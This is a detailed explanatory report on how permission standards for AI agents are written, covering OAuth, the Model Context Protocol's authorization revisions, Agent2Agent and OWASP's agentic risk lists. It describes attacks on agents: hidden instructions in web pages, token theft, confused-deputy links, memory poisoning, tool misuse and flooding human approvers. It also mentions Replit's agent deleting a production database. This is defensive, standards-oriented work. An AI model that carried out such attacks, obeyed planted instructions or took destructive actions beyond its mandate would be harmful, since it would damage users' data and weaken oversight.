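# Who writes the permission standards for autonomous AI agents

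## What a permission standard is, and what agents inherited

A permission standard is a published specification or guideline that sets out how software gets authority to act for someone, what that authority covers, how one program may pass it to another, and how the person who gave it can check or withdraw it. The most widely used one, OAuth, dates from 2007 and lets a person connect one web service to another without sharing a password. Since 2024, AI companies, standards bodies, government agencies and payment networks have been adapting OAuth for AI agents or writing new permission standards for them. An AI agent is software that calls a language model in a loop and uses tools or services to complete a task, such as editing code or buying things.

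A language model only produces text. To move money or change a calendar, it needs a surrounding program to turn some of that text into requests to other companies' systems, which accept or refuse them. Permission standards govern that response, so they are one possible way to limit what agents do alone. They are voluntary, at least at first, and most of the bodies that write them cannot make anyone comply.

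### A flight and a calendar entry

A traveler might tell an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $600 and add it to her calendar. The agent first checks when she is free, so the calendar provider has to decide whether it may see all her appointments, only Friday's, or none. The agent then searches for fares on travel sites, whose operators differ on whether they want automated visitors. When it finds a seat for $580, the airline has to decide whether to sell it in her name, and the card issuer has to decide whether to pay. Finally, the agent goes back to the calendar provider, this time to write an entry.

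The agent might also hand the fare search to a second agent run by a travel company, so the airline would receive a request from a program the traveler has never heard of. If she later changes her mind, every company that gave an agent access has to be told that the permission has ended. The $600 limit is the hardest part to enforce because it exists only in her instruction to the agent. Unless the airline or the card issuer receives the limit in a form its systems can check, only the agent enforces it.

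The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's core protocols. Its blog post *Agentic AI communications* (2026) uses a restaurant booking to illustrate the same problem. The post asks how the booking agent would get the diner's credentials, how anyone could limit what the agent learns about the diner, and what happens when the card company runs its second identity check on a buyer that is software.

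Authentication proves who or what is making a request. Authorization decides what an authenticated party may do. Delegation passes authority from a person or system to an agent, or from one agent to another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that there are two parties to authenticate, the agent software and the human behind it. The airline has to authenticate both, get evidence that the traveler passed some authority to the agent, and judge whether that authority covers this seat at this price.

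Many agents impersonate the user instead of using delegation. The traveler gives the agent her password or a logged-in browser, so the airline's system treats the agent as an ordinary customer and records that she bought the ticket herself. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect long passwords that any program with a copy can use.

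Specialists disagree about which of these terms fits OAuth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) classes it as access delegation, despite its name, because it never defines what the user herself may do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) calls it an authorization mechanism and reserves "access control" for an organization's standing rules. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since under both descriptions OAuth records what a user has let a program do on her behalf.

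### An OAuth 2.0 exchange, step by step

OAuth replaced the practice of giving outside applications a user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines the current version, lists the problems with that practice. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and got access to the whole account with no time limit. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed the password and everything it protected.

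Hardt's text separates four roles. The resource owner is the user. The client is the application that wants access, which is the agent in the flight example. The resource server holds the data, here the calendar. The authorization server checks the user's identity and issues credentials. The calendar company may run both servers or combine them in one. Before the agent requests access, its developer registers it with the authorization server, supplies a return address, and receives a public client identifier and often a secret.

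1. The agent sends the traveler's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the client identifier, the return address, a value for matching the reply to the request, and a scope. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as `calendar.read` or `calendar.write`, and the authorization server decides which labels exist and what they mean.
2. The authorization server authenticates the traveler, by whatever method it likes, and asks whether she agrees. Her password goes to this server and never to the agent.
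3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent's return address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity, normally with its secret. The server checks that it issued this code to this client and that the return address matches.
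5. The server replies with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime (an hour, in Hardt's example). It may grant less than the agent requested, in which case it must tell the agent so. It may add a refresh token, which the agent can later exchange for new access tokens.
6. The agent presents the access token to the calendar server with each request. The server checks the token and, if it is valid and covers the request, responds.

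Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. After step 5, however, anyone who obtains the token, including a thief, can usually use it, because most access tokens are bearer tokens. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash.

The traveler takes part only at the beginning. With a refresh token, the agent can return to her calendar for months. Under another variant of the protocol, the client credentials grant, a program gets a token with no user involved, either for its own resources or under an earlier arrangement. The calendar company's token doesn't work at the airline, which needs its own registration, consent screen and token. Neither token has to mention the $600. A scope such as `flights.book` names an action but not the route, date or price, which belong to the particular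 task. *Beyond OAuth* describes a scope, in programmers' terms, as covering the operator but not the operands. Later extensions to OAuth can carry these details, but the basic exchange has no standard place for them.

### From a half-page draft to RFC 6749

By 2006 several web companies, including Flickr, Google and Yahoo, had each invented a way to avoid password sharing, but none of these methods worked with the others, according to *Background*, Parecki's history of the standard. Blaine Cook, the chief architect at Twitter, wanted a published open standard that did the same thing, with common software libraries. *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* (Messina, 2007) describes two modest needs behind the standard. Members of the bookmarking site Ma.gnolia who signed in through OpenID had no password to give to desktop widgets, and Twitter could not adopt OpenID while its programming interface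 required passwords.

*Flickr, Twitter, OAuth* (2009), a participant's memoir, describes how a few people wrote the first draft of OAuth one night over whiskey. They compared the existing company schemes, picked the smallest set of features compatible with them, and filled half a page. People from Google and AOL joined, Eran Hammer became editor, and the group declared version 1.0 final before the end of 2007. The work then moved to the IETF, which published the first version in April 2010 as an informational document.

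By then Hammer and the IETF's working group had turned to a second version, meant to be simpler and to suit mobile apps. According to Parecki, the group soon split between web developers, who wanted something small, and corporate software vendors, who needed it to fit complicated existing systems. Facebook, Google, Salesforce and others built their services from the tenth draft, issued in July 2010, and seldom went back to update them. Most of the web developers left to work on their products. Over 22 more revisions, those who remained moved the parts they disagreed on into separate documents, until they had to rename the "protocol" a "framework". Hardt's final text concedes that the framework on its own is likely to produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

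Hammer resigned in July 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and took his name off the specification. In a blog post he called it "the biggest professional disappointment of my career". He blamed a clash of cultures in which corporate requirements had won, and he complained that the group left every hard question for each implementer to settle, which would make work for consultants. He also objected that version 2.0 had removed all signatures and cryptography from the protocol itself and relied on TLS, which encrypts the connection, according to extracts that Carvalho (2012) forwarded to a web standards mailing list. Version 1.0 had let a client sign its requests with a secret that someone who stole a token would also need, but under 2.0 the token alone was generally enough to gain access.

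Others took it more calmly. Tschofenig (2012), in *Re: Oauth blog post*, wrote as one of the group's chairs that an editor had stepped down because the group rejected some of his design choices, chiefly one about security, and that such things happen in other groups too. Tim Bray, then at Google, replied in *Oauth2 dead* (2012) that the new version already worked well for large numbers of applications and that the IETF should publish it. Dick Hardt of Microsoft took over as editor, and the IETF published the text in October 2012 as RFC 6749. (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the IETF's name for its numbered documents.)

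Hammer's prediction of incompatibility was only partly right. Parecki finds that most services made similar choices anyway, so their interfaces look much alike. His complaint about security has held up better. Flanagan reports that the OAuth group was still debating in September 2026 how best to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy would be useless. The group already had one mechanism for this and was considering another.

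### Where agents strain the design

OAuth was designed for clients known in advance. Willison (2024) notes that a developer has to create an application at GitHub or Twitter before using OAuth there, which is a small chore for a phone app that connects to four or five services. But an agent may discover halfway through a task that the cheapest fare is on an airline its developer has never dealt with. The airline can let unfamiliar software register itself, but South warns that an open registration endpoint produces many anonymous clients, which defeats much of the purpose of registering. Even a registered identifier is less informative than it used to be. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and that an attacker who slips instructions into an agent's prompt can misuse its access without changing the underlying model, in which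 case the identifier and secret would still be accepted.

They also assumed that a person would be present and understand the request at the moment of consent. The Internet-Draft *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. On Tuesday afternoon a screen asks her to approve `parks.book` and `calendar.write`, without mentioning the picnic. She may well take it for a phishing attempt, and she cannot ask which park or what it costs, since the screen offers only yes or no. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it has no official standing. If a fare to Lisbon drops at three in the morning, the agent must either wake the traveler or already hold a permission broad enough to buy without her. South expects that people with many agents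 will face thousands of such requests and will start approving them by reflex.

The permission standards that agents inherited were also designed for fixed tasks. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's photos, and anyone who consents knows roughly what will follow. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so neither the user nor the developer can list the necessary scopes in advance, and it is tempting to request all of them. Delegation to other agents makes this worse. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well but has no means of chaining several. An agent that passes its token to the travel company's agent passes on everything the token allows, including calendar access if the scope covers it. The traveler would want attenuation, the narrowing of authority each time it changes hands, so that the second agent could only search for fares.

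How serious this is depends on where the agent works. South's paper argues that OAuth 2.1, the updated version, works well enough inside one organization while the user waits for the result, and that problems begin when agents cross company boundaries or work unattended. Otsuka and colleagues go much further, arguing that designers can't build identity for agents by extending systems made for humans and must start again from first principles. South's division seems more useful because it matches what already works. By that division, the traveler's errand is still a problem, since it involves at least three companies and may finish while she sleeps.

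Hardt himself now favors replacing OAuth. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record him telling the OAuth group in June that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need". He was not neutral, because he was recommending an alternative protocol called AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. At the same meeting, Pieter Kasselman said that replacing such infrastructure could take nearly a decade. If that is right, agents will be using some version of OAuth for years.

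### Who writes such texts, and what makes them bind

The IETF is an open standards organization. Anyone may join its mailing lists and submit a draft, which becomes a standard only after public review and broad agreement among the participants. In a membership consortium, such as the FIDO Alliance for sign-in technology or the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, organizations generally pay a fee to join and have a say in what the group does. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, relies on volunteers and publishes guidance. Its list of the ten main risks in agent applications includes advice on reducing them but, as Otsuka and colleagues note, defines no identity protocol. The main government agency here is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which consults the public and then decides for itself what to publish. A single vendor can also write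 a protocol for its own products and invite others to use it, as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data.

The IETF's blog post argues that work done in a standards organization usually reaches further than one vendor's work because it reflects more people's needs. MCP, which began as one vendor's work, doesn't fit that argument well. South already described it as the leader in adoption in October 2025, less than a year after its release, although its first design had no authentication. A company that ships first can gain users while a committee is still agreeing on terms, but it may have to add security later.

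Software that gets a protocol wrong tends to fail at once, because the other side returns an error, but a company can ignore a guideline for years without anything breaking, or without noticing that something has. Both protocols and guidelines can still become compulsory in practice, in several ways.

A standard can become binding through procurement, when a buyer writes it into contracts and suppliers must comply or lose the sale. The US Defense Department does this with a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information, which NIST has no power to impose on contractors. A bank could do the same with a company that sells it agents. Legislators can also refer to a standard or reward those who follow it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to officially recognized European standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. There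 is little law yet on agents' permissions that could refer to a standard. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the United States had no federal legislation on AI identity, and that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

In certification, a third party tests products against a standard and lists those that pass, as the OpenID Foundation does for OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on OAuth. The certificate has force only if customers, insurers or business partners require it.

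OAuth spread mainly because services shut out applications that did not use it. Twitter began doing this to outside applications at the end of August 2010. Two years later, Bray wrote that for a growing share of Google's services the choice was "OAuth 2 or nothing". No regulator was involved, and developers who disliked the standard could only give up on reaching Google's users. James Roper, a reader, commented on Bray's post that this proved little about the quality of the text, since Google could have imposed any specification it liked, including its own. Roper thought the firms that needed a clear common standard were the small ones, which had no such power. The timing partly supports him. Facebook, Google and Salesforce had built their services on the tenth draft of OAuth 2.0, and outside developers had to follow what those services accepted two years before the standard was finished.

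## Model companies publish the first agent protocols, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without authorization rules, and developers adopted it before it had any. Its maintainers added some in March 2025 and have revised them three times since, mostly by incorporating OAuth documents that others had written. Google released its Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to exchange tasks, in April 2025. A2A covered authentication from the start but leaves authorization to whoever runs the agent.

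### November 2024: servers on the user's own computer

Before MCP, every new data source needed its own connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under MCP, a company writes one server, a program that offers tools such as "create a calendar event", and any application with an MCP client can use those tools. The client passes the model's requests to the server and returns the results. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

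The first Model Context Protocol servers ran on the user's machine. The Claude Desktop app started them as separate processes and exchanged messages with them directly, according to Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The protocol's maintainers left authentication and authorization out of the first specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024). This was defensible while servers stayed local, because a program that a user starts on her own laptop already has her rights there and can read a key from its settings. Once companies put servers on the internet, anyone who knew the address could send a request.

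### March 2025: OAuth comes in

The March 26, 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added a new way to reach servers over the web and "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1" (Model Context Protocol, 2025, changelog). OAuth 2.1 is an IETF draft that merges OAuth 2.0 with later security fixes. The revision required every MCP client that used the framework to implement one of those fixes, PKCE. With PKCE, the client creates a secret for each login and at first sends only a scrambled form of it. The client must reveal the secret to exchange the authorization code for a token, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.

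The authorization section of Model Context Protocol (2025) uses two further OAuth specifications. Under RFC 8414, an authorization server lists its addresses in a standard file, so an agent can find the login page of a service it has never used. RFC 7591, Dynamic Client Registration, lets the agent register itself with that server. The protocol's maintainers recommended it because the servers a client will connect to cannot all be known in advance. Kenton Varda, a Cloudflare engineer quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that practically nobody had implemented RFC 7591 before MCP. He also liked that the program around the model handles the login, so the model never sees the key.

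Objections to the March text came within days. Its worked example had the MCP server issue its own tokens, although the text also allowed a separate authorization server. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, argued that the text and diagrams had confused people into thinking the MCP server must handle authorization itself. Merging OAuth's two server roles would have required a calendar company, for example, to build a second login system alongside its existing one.

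### June 2025: a token for one server only

The June revision explicitly separated the two roles. Its changelog classifies MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens and need not issue them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each server names its authorization server in a published file that follows the RFC 9728 format. Identity specialists outside Anthropic did much of the arguing. Parecki (2025) thanked nine people for discussions he called "extremely long", and Amazon Web Services describes its own contributions in *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*.

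The same revision addressed token theft. Suppose the traveler's agent connects to a fare-search server run by a thief, and this server names the airline's authorization server as its own. The traveler sees the airline's genuine login page and approves the request. Her agent then sends the resulting token to the thief, who uses it at the airline. Under RFC 8707, the client must name the server it wants the token for. The authorization server writes that name into the token, and the airline refuses any token that names a different server. The June text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires MCP clients to send the name even to authorization servers that ignore it, but the protection depends on the authorization server supporting it (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026).

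A related rule forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service without checking that the token was meant for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that this lets callers get around security controls. It also covers the confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into using it on the attacker's behalf. Some MCP servers connect many agents to an outside service under a single client identifier. In the attack described, the user has already approved that identifier, and her browser holds a cookie recording the approval. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she follows it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. An MCP server that shares one identifier this way must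 therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before sending her to the outside service.

Because the ban on passthrough stops a server from forwarding the user's token, the server needs another credential for the service behind it. The developer peteski22 (2025) complained in November that the June specification had no standard way to get one. Grafana's official server, for example, read a service-account token from its settings, and such a token identifies the account, not the person making the request.

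### November 2025: registration and scopes

Eight days after that complaint, a protocol update partly addressed it. The November 25 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) lists "URL mode elicitation", which lets a server send the user to a web page in the middle of a task. The user can sign in to the outside service there without the agent ever handling the password.

The maintainers also let agents ask for scopes as they need them. A server that receives a token with too little access replies with an error naming the missing scope, and the client sends the user back to approve it. The traveler's agent could start with `calendar.read` and request `calendar.write` only after buying the ticket, so there is less reason to request everything at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which contains the current rules, has the client request its earlier scopes again along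 with the new one to avoid losing them. Permissions therefore accumulate, and this procedure has no step for giving one back when the task is over. A server may also determine the necessary scope from the details of a request. An airline could require separate approval for expensive fares, but the traveler's own $600 limit would still not be communicated to anyone.

Self-registration allowed anonymous clients, a weakness South had warned about. The November revision therefore recommended another method, Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's identifier is a web address, from which the authorization server fetches a file describing the client. Nobody can easily claim an address on someone else's domain, so the server can decide which domains to trust. The method works less well for desktop programs, which receive the login reply on the user's own machine, where other software can pose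 as them. The MCP specification of July 2026 still cited the first version of an IETF draft for the method, so a protocol that began with one vendor was recommending it to developers before the IETF had settled it.

### July 2026: no more sessions

Until July 2026, an agent opened a session with a remote MCP server, received a session ID and attached it to every later request. The server's operator had to either send all those requests to the same machine or give its machines a shared store of sessions. The May announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the maintainers removed sessions so that any machine could answer any request.

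They made this change for scale, but it also affects permissions. Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since December 2025, warn that teams can no longer count on the connection to carry context from one request to the next. If an airline wants to keep a half-finished booking, it gives the agent a reference to send back with later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this reference as "a name, not a capability", so the airline should check the caller's permission every time, though that advice is not binding. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the reference can use the booking.

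The security company Akamai saw new openings for attack in the revised protocol, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Attackers might alter the state that clients now hold, or send a request whose headers don't match its body to get past a filter that reads only the headers. The first attack depends on how carefully each developer checks the state that clients return. The second works only on servers that ignore the new rule to reject such mismatches.

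Another change addresses mix-up attacks on agents that use many authorization servers. In such an attack, a hostile server gets the client to send it a code that an honest server issued. Under RFC 9207, the honest server adds its name to the reply, and the client compares this with the name it recorded before the login began. MCP clients must now make this comparison whenever a name is present, but the rule for authorization servers is only that they "should" include one. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it includes one, the client continues the login and the attack still works. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

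The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, sixteen months after recommending it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so developers have time to move. Dhamsania (2026) points out in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that servers from the first year may still follow rules the maintainers have since replaced.

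In *Enterprise-Ready MCP*, Parecki (2025) wrote that company administrators expect to put AI tools under single sign-on, the central login through which they control what employees can use. Parecki worked at Okta, which sells such logins. An optional extension to the core protocol, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, addresses this expectation. It became stable in June 2026 and moves consent from the user to the company's login provider, according to SlashID, a security vendor. An employee's agent can then connect to an approved service without asking her each time.

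### What the current text makes mandatory

As is common in internet standards, the specification uses a capitalized MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for a free choice. The main rules of July 2026 are grouped by these terms below.

| Subject | Mandatory | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization rules as a whole | | Optional; recommended for servers on the web |
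| OAuth 2.1 | Authorization servers implement it | |
| Finding the authorization server | MCP servers publish its location; clients use that file | |
| Registration | Clients obtain an identifier | Metadata documents recommended; self-registration allowed but deprecated |
| PKCE | Clients use it, and stop if the authorization server does not support it | |
| Intended recipient of a token | Clients name the server; servers reject tokens for anyone else | |
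| Issuer's name | Clients check it when present | Authorization servers include it |
| Scopes | Clients accept the server's list for the current operation | Clients request only what they need |
| Token lifetime | | Authorization servers keep access tokens short-lived |
| Human approval of tool calls | | Recommended |

The first row qualifies most of the others. SC Media's brief reports that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", but that applies only to those who choose to support the authorization rules. The November 2025 text from Model Context Protocol (2025) also let a client and server agree on a custom method. Every server that offers tools must still "implement proper access controls", but the maintainers don't define "proper". Local servers are supposed to skip the authorization rules and take their credentials from the computer's settings, much as in 2024.

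### Consent and human approval

The introduction to one version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, so it lacks the binding sense that the same page reserves for the word in capitals. The maintainers add that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level and that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

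*Tools* uses the capitalized form, but it too goes no stronger than SHOULD, so its safeguards are recommended, not required. Under these recommendations, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show which tools the model can reach, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and display what it is about to send. An agent can therefore buy the traveler's ticket without asking her and still comply fully with MCP, provided its token covers the purchase.

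The July revision allows a server to ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the user's client, a limit the maintainers had previously only recommended. The server can interrupt a call to ask, for example, whether to delete three files, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, according to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026). However, the answer comes from the client, and the server has no standard proof that a person gave it.

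In their November 2026 roadmap, the maintainers acknowledge the larger problem that MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), while more and more callers are agents whose users are absent. Existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The roadmap includes tokens tied to a cryptographic key, a standard way for agents to identify themselves, and narrower authority for sub-agents. It also lists evidence that a human is present as a topic still under discussion. The next release is due on March 30, 2027, the first under the twice-yearly schedule that Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

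### How far a client may trust a tool's label

Users would soon tire of approving every call, so an application needs a way to tell harmless calls from dangerous ones. Since March 2025, servers have been able to annotate each tool, for example as read-only or potentially destructive. An application could run the read-only tools without asking and request approval for the rest.

Each server supplies its own annotations, and nobody is required to check them. A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients MUST therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. The labels cannot safely replace a permission prompt for the servers a user has most reason to worry about.

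Even accurate labels can't prevent every leak. The traveler's calendar tool may be correctly labeled read-only, but if a travel site returns a page with hidden instructions and the agent also has an email tool, it may send her appointments to a stranger. A March 2026 post from Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that the risk comes from the combination of tools in use, not from any single server. It cites a reader's proposal to label tools by whether they read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out, and to have the software around the model block any run that combines all three. This rule would stop the calendar leak, but only if the labels were accurate.

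Dhamsania reports that Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, measured a 78.3% attack success rate with five MCP servers connected to one agent. That fits the argument, but without the rate for a single server, it doesn't show how much combining servers raises the success rate.

### Agent2Agent

Google announced A2A with more than fifty partner companies. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A would let the traveler's agent hand the fare search to the travel company's agent and get a result back. An agent that accepts such work publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and the kinds of credentials it takes. OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services, supplies the credential options: an API key, a password or token in the request header, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS, in which both sides identify themselves with certificates.

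The calling agent reads the receiving agent's card, obtains a credential outside A2A, and attaches it to each request. The receiving agent must authenticate every request in the way its card declares. Whoever runs the receiving agent decides what the caller may then do, and A2A has no format of its own for a limit such as "search for fares but don't buy". If the receiving agent needs another credential partway through a task, it can pause the task and report this, but the caller must again obtain the credential outside the protocol. Optional signatures on cards, added later, let a reader detect a forged or altered card.

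### What the companies gained

Anthropic's launch post presents MCP as a remedy for fragmented integrations. The protocol also served Anthropic's interests, because each server that an outside company writes makes Claude more useful at no cost to Anthropic. Companies would have had less reason to write servers that only Claude could use, so Anthropic had good reason to let competitors use the protocol. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. By July 2026, the protocol's main software libraries were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release post.

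The cloud companies sell the infrastructure that agents run on, and they are fairly open about it in that post. Microsoft credits MCP with taking its Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands. AWS, which contributed the extension for long-running tasks, promotes its own service for hosting MCP servers. Removing sessions made such hosting cheaper and simpler, which may help explain why it was among the changes developers requested most.

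Google's reasons for A2A were probably similar, since it too sells a platform for building and running agents. An A2A agent needn't reveal its tools or memory, so Google's partners could offer agents that work on their customers' data without opening their systems to other companies' agents. Companies that run MCP servers gain usage. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, told MCP's maintainers that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

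## OWASP and the security checklists, 2025 to 2026

OWASP's volunteers write non-binding advice on details that protocols leave unspecified, such as what MCP's "proper access controls" should be.

OWASP's advice can still reach people who never chose it. OWASP is best known for its Top 10 list of web application security flaws, which dates from 2003 and serves as a shared checklist for developers and testers. Card networks require merchants by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and version 3.2.1 cited OWASP's guide as an example of the practices developers had to keep up with.

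### From seventeen threats to a Top 10

OWASP (2024) announced its Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024, and the group released a taxonomy of threats to agents two months later. The updated edition, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes seventeen threats and gives countermeasures for each. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and later relies on. In one scenario, someone repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records chartered flights as free.

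OWASP presented the first draft of a shorter list on a global call, with gatherings in Athens, Las Vegas, London and Tel Aviv, and then invited public comment. It published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. At the launch, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matched six of the ten entries to named incidents.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
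|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or other component brings in malicious instructions | GitHub's MCP server |
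| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information steers later behavior | Google's Gemini |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge or alter messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing agent gets a person to approve something harmful | None |
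| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that "these are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident for identity and privilege abuse, the entry closest to permission standards. The Auto-GPT case was a demonstration by a security firm.

OWASP also keeps an older Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). That list reached its 2026 edition in August, while the agentic list was still in its first edition, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The older list has an entry for excess autonomy that the agentic list lacks.

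### Tool misuse, borrowed authority and excess autonomy

An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an MCP tool that takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words the input so that the agent treats valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the data to an outsider. It has permission for both steps, so a server that checks only its token would allow them.

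OWASP's taxonomy recommends countering tool misuse by checking each call before it runs, limiting how often an agent may use a tool, setting clear bounds on its operations and logging every call. The Top 10 adds credentials that expire immediately after use, according to extracts published by Descope, which sells identity software. Expiring credentials would not have prevented the deletion, because the whole attack takes place within one task, but checking what the agent was about to delete might have.

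In the example for identity and privilege abuse, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. When the assistant hands over part of a job, the token leaks to a second agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public. This is the confused deputy problem from the MCP security guidance, except that the second agent never needed the token's authority.

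According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's remedies are permissions limited to one task and a set time, separate identities and contexts for each agent, and a fresh authorization check for every action. Chris Hughes, who runs that newsletter and reviewed the list, expects organizations to find this hard, since they have long struggled to manage access even for human users. The taxonomy goes further and advises against passing privileges between agents unless a predefined workflow explicitly authorizes it. That would suit a bank whose agents follow a fixed process, but the traveler's agent has no such workflow, since it may discover the travel company's agent halfway through its search.

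The LLM list calls excess autonomy "Excessive Agency" and ranked it eighth in the 2023–24 edition, sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. ThreatLocker, another security vendor, breaks it down into giving an agent more data than it needs, more tools than it needs, and more freedom to act without oversight than the task justifies. For agents, Sotiropoulos recommends narrow tool scopes, sandboxes that isolate the agent from other systems, and approval for each action. The taxonomy calls for human confirmation only when the risk is high.

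The taxonomy lists a weakness in human approval as a separate threat. In a scenario about expense claims, an attacker causes an agent to send its human reviewers thousands of trivial approval requests, until they start approving large fraudulent payments without proper checks. The suggested defense is to automate low-risk decisions and save people's attention for the others. Someone still has to decide which decisions are low-risk, and MCP's unverified tool labels are little help.

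### Least agency

The agentic list sets out a general principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, which sells login software, contrasts this limit on how freely an agent can act before checking back with someone with least privilege, the much older rule that a program should have access only to what its job requires.

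In the flight example, least privilege would let the agent see only Friday's appointments and make one purchase of up to $600. The agent could still buy a nonrefundable ticket for a 5 a.m. flight with two connections, and the traveler might learn of it from her card statement. Under least agency, it could compare fares freely but would have to show her the chosen flight before paying. It might also have to ask before bringing in the travel company's agent. If she only wanted to know the cheapest fare, she wouldn't need an agent that can buy tickets.

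Neither basic OAuth nor MCP requires an agent to ask the user before paying, so least agency depends mostly on whoever builds the software around the model.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that an unnamed donor had given it the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which could make this easier to enforce. *ACS* describes a common way for agent platforms to expose hooks, which are points where outside software can step in while the agent runs. A company could write a safety policy once and apply it across different agent frameworks. Software at a hook just before payment could, for instance, block any fare above $600 or pause the agent until the traveler answers. Enforcing the limit would then no longer depend on the model, although the airline would have to trust the agent's platform.

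### Who writes and ranks the entries

John Sotiropoulos chaired the agentic Top 10, with Keren Katz as co-lead. Sotiropoulos also runs the wider initiative with Ron Del Rosario, whom the taxonomy lists as an SAP employee. The Top 10 had over 100 contributors according to OWASP's press release (2025), and "hundreds" according to the launch post. Joining takes little effort, and the 30,000 members OWASP celebrated in September are LinkedIn members. Far fewer people do the writing.

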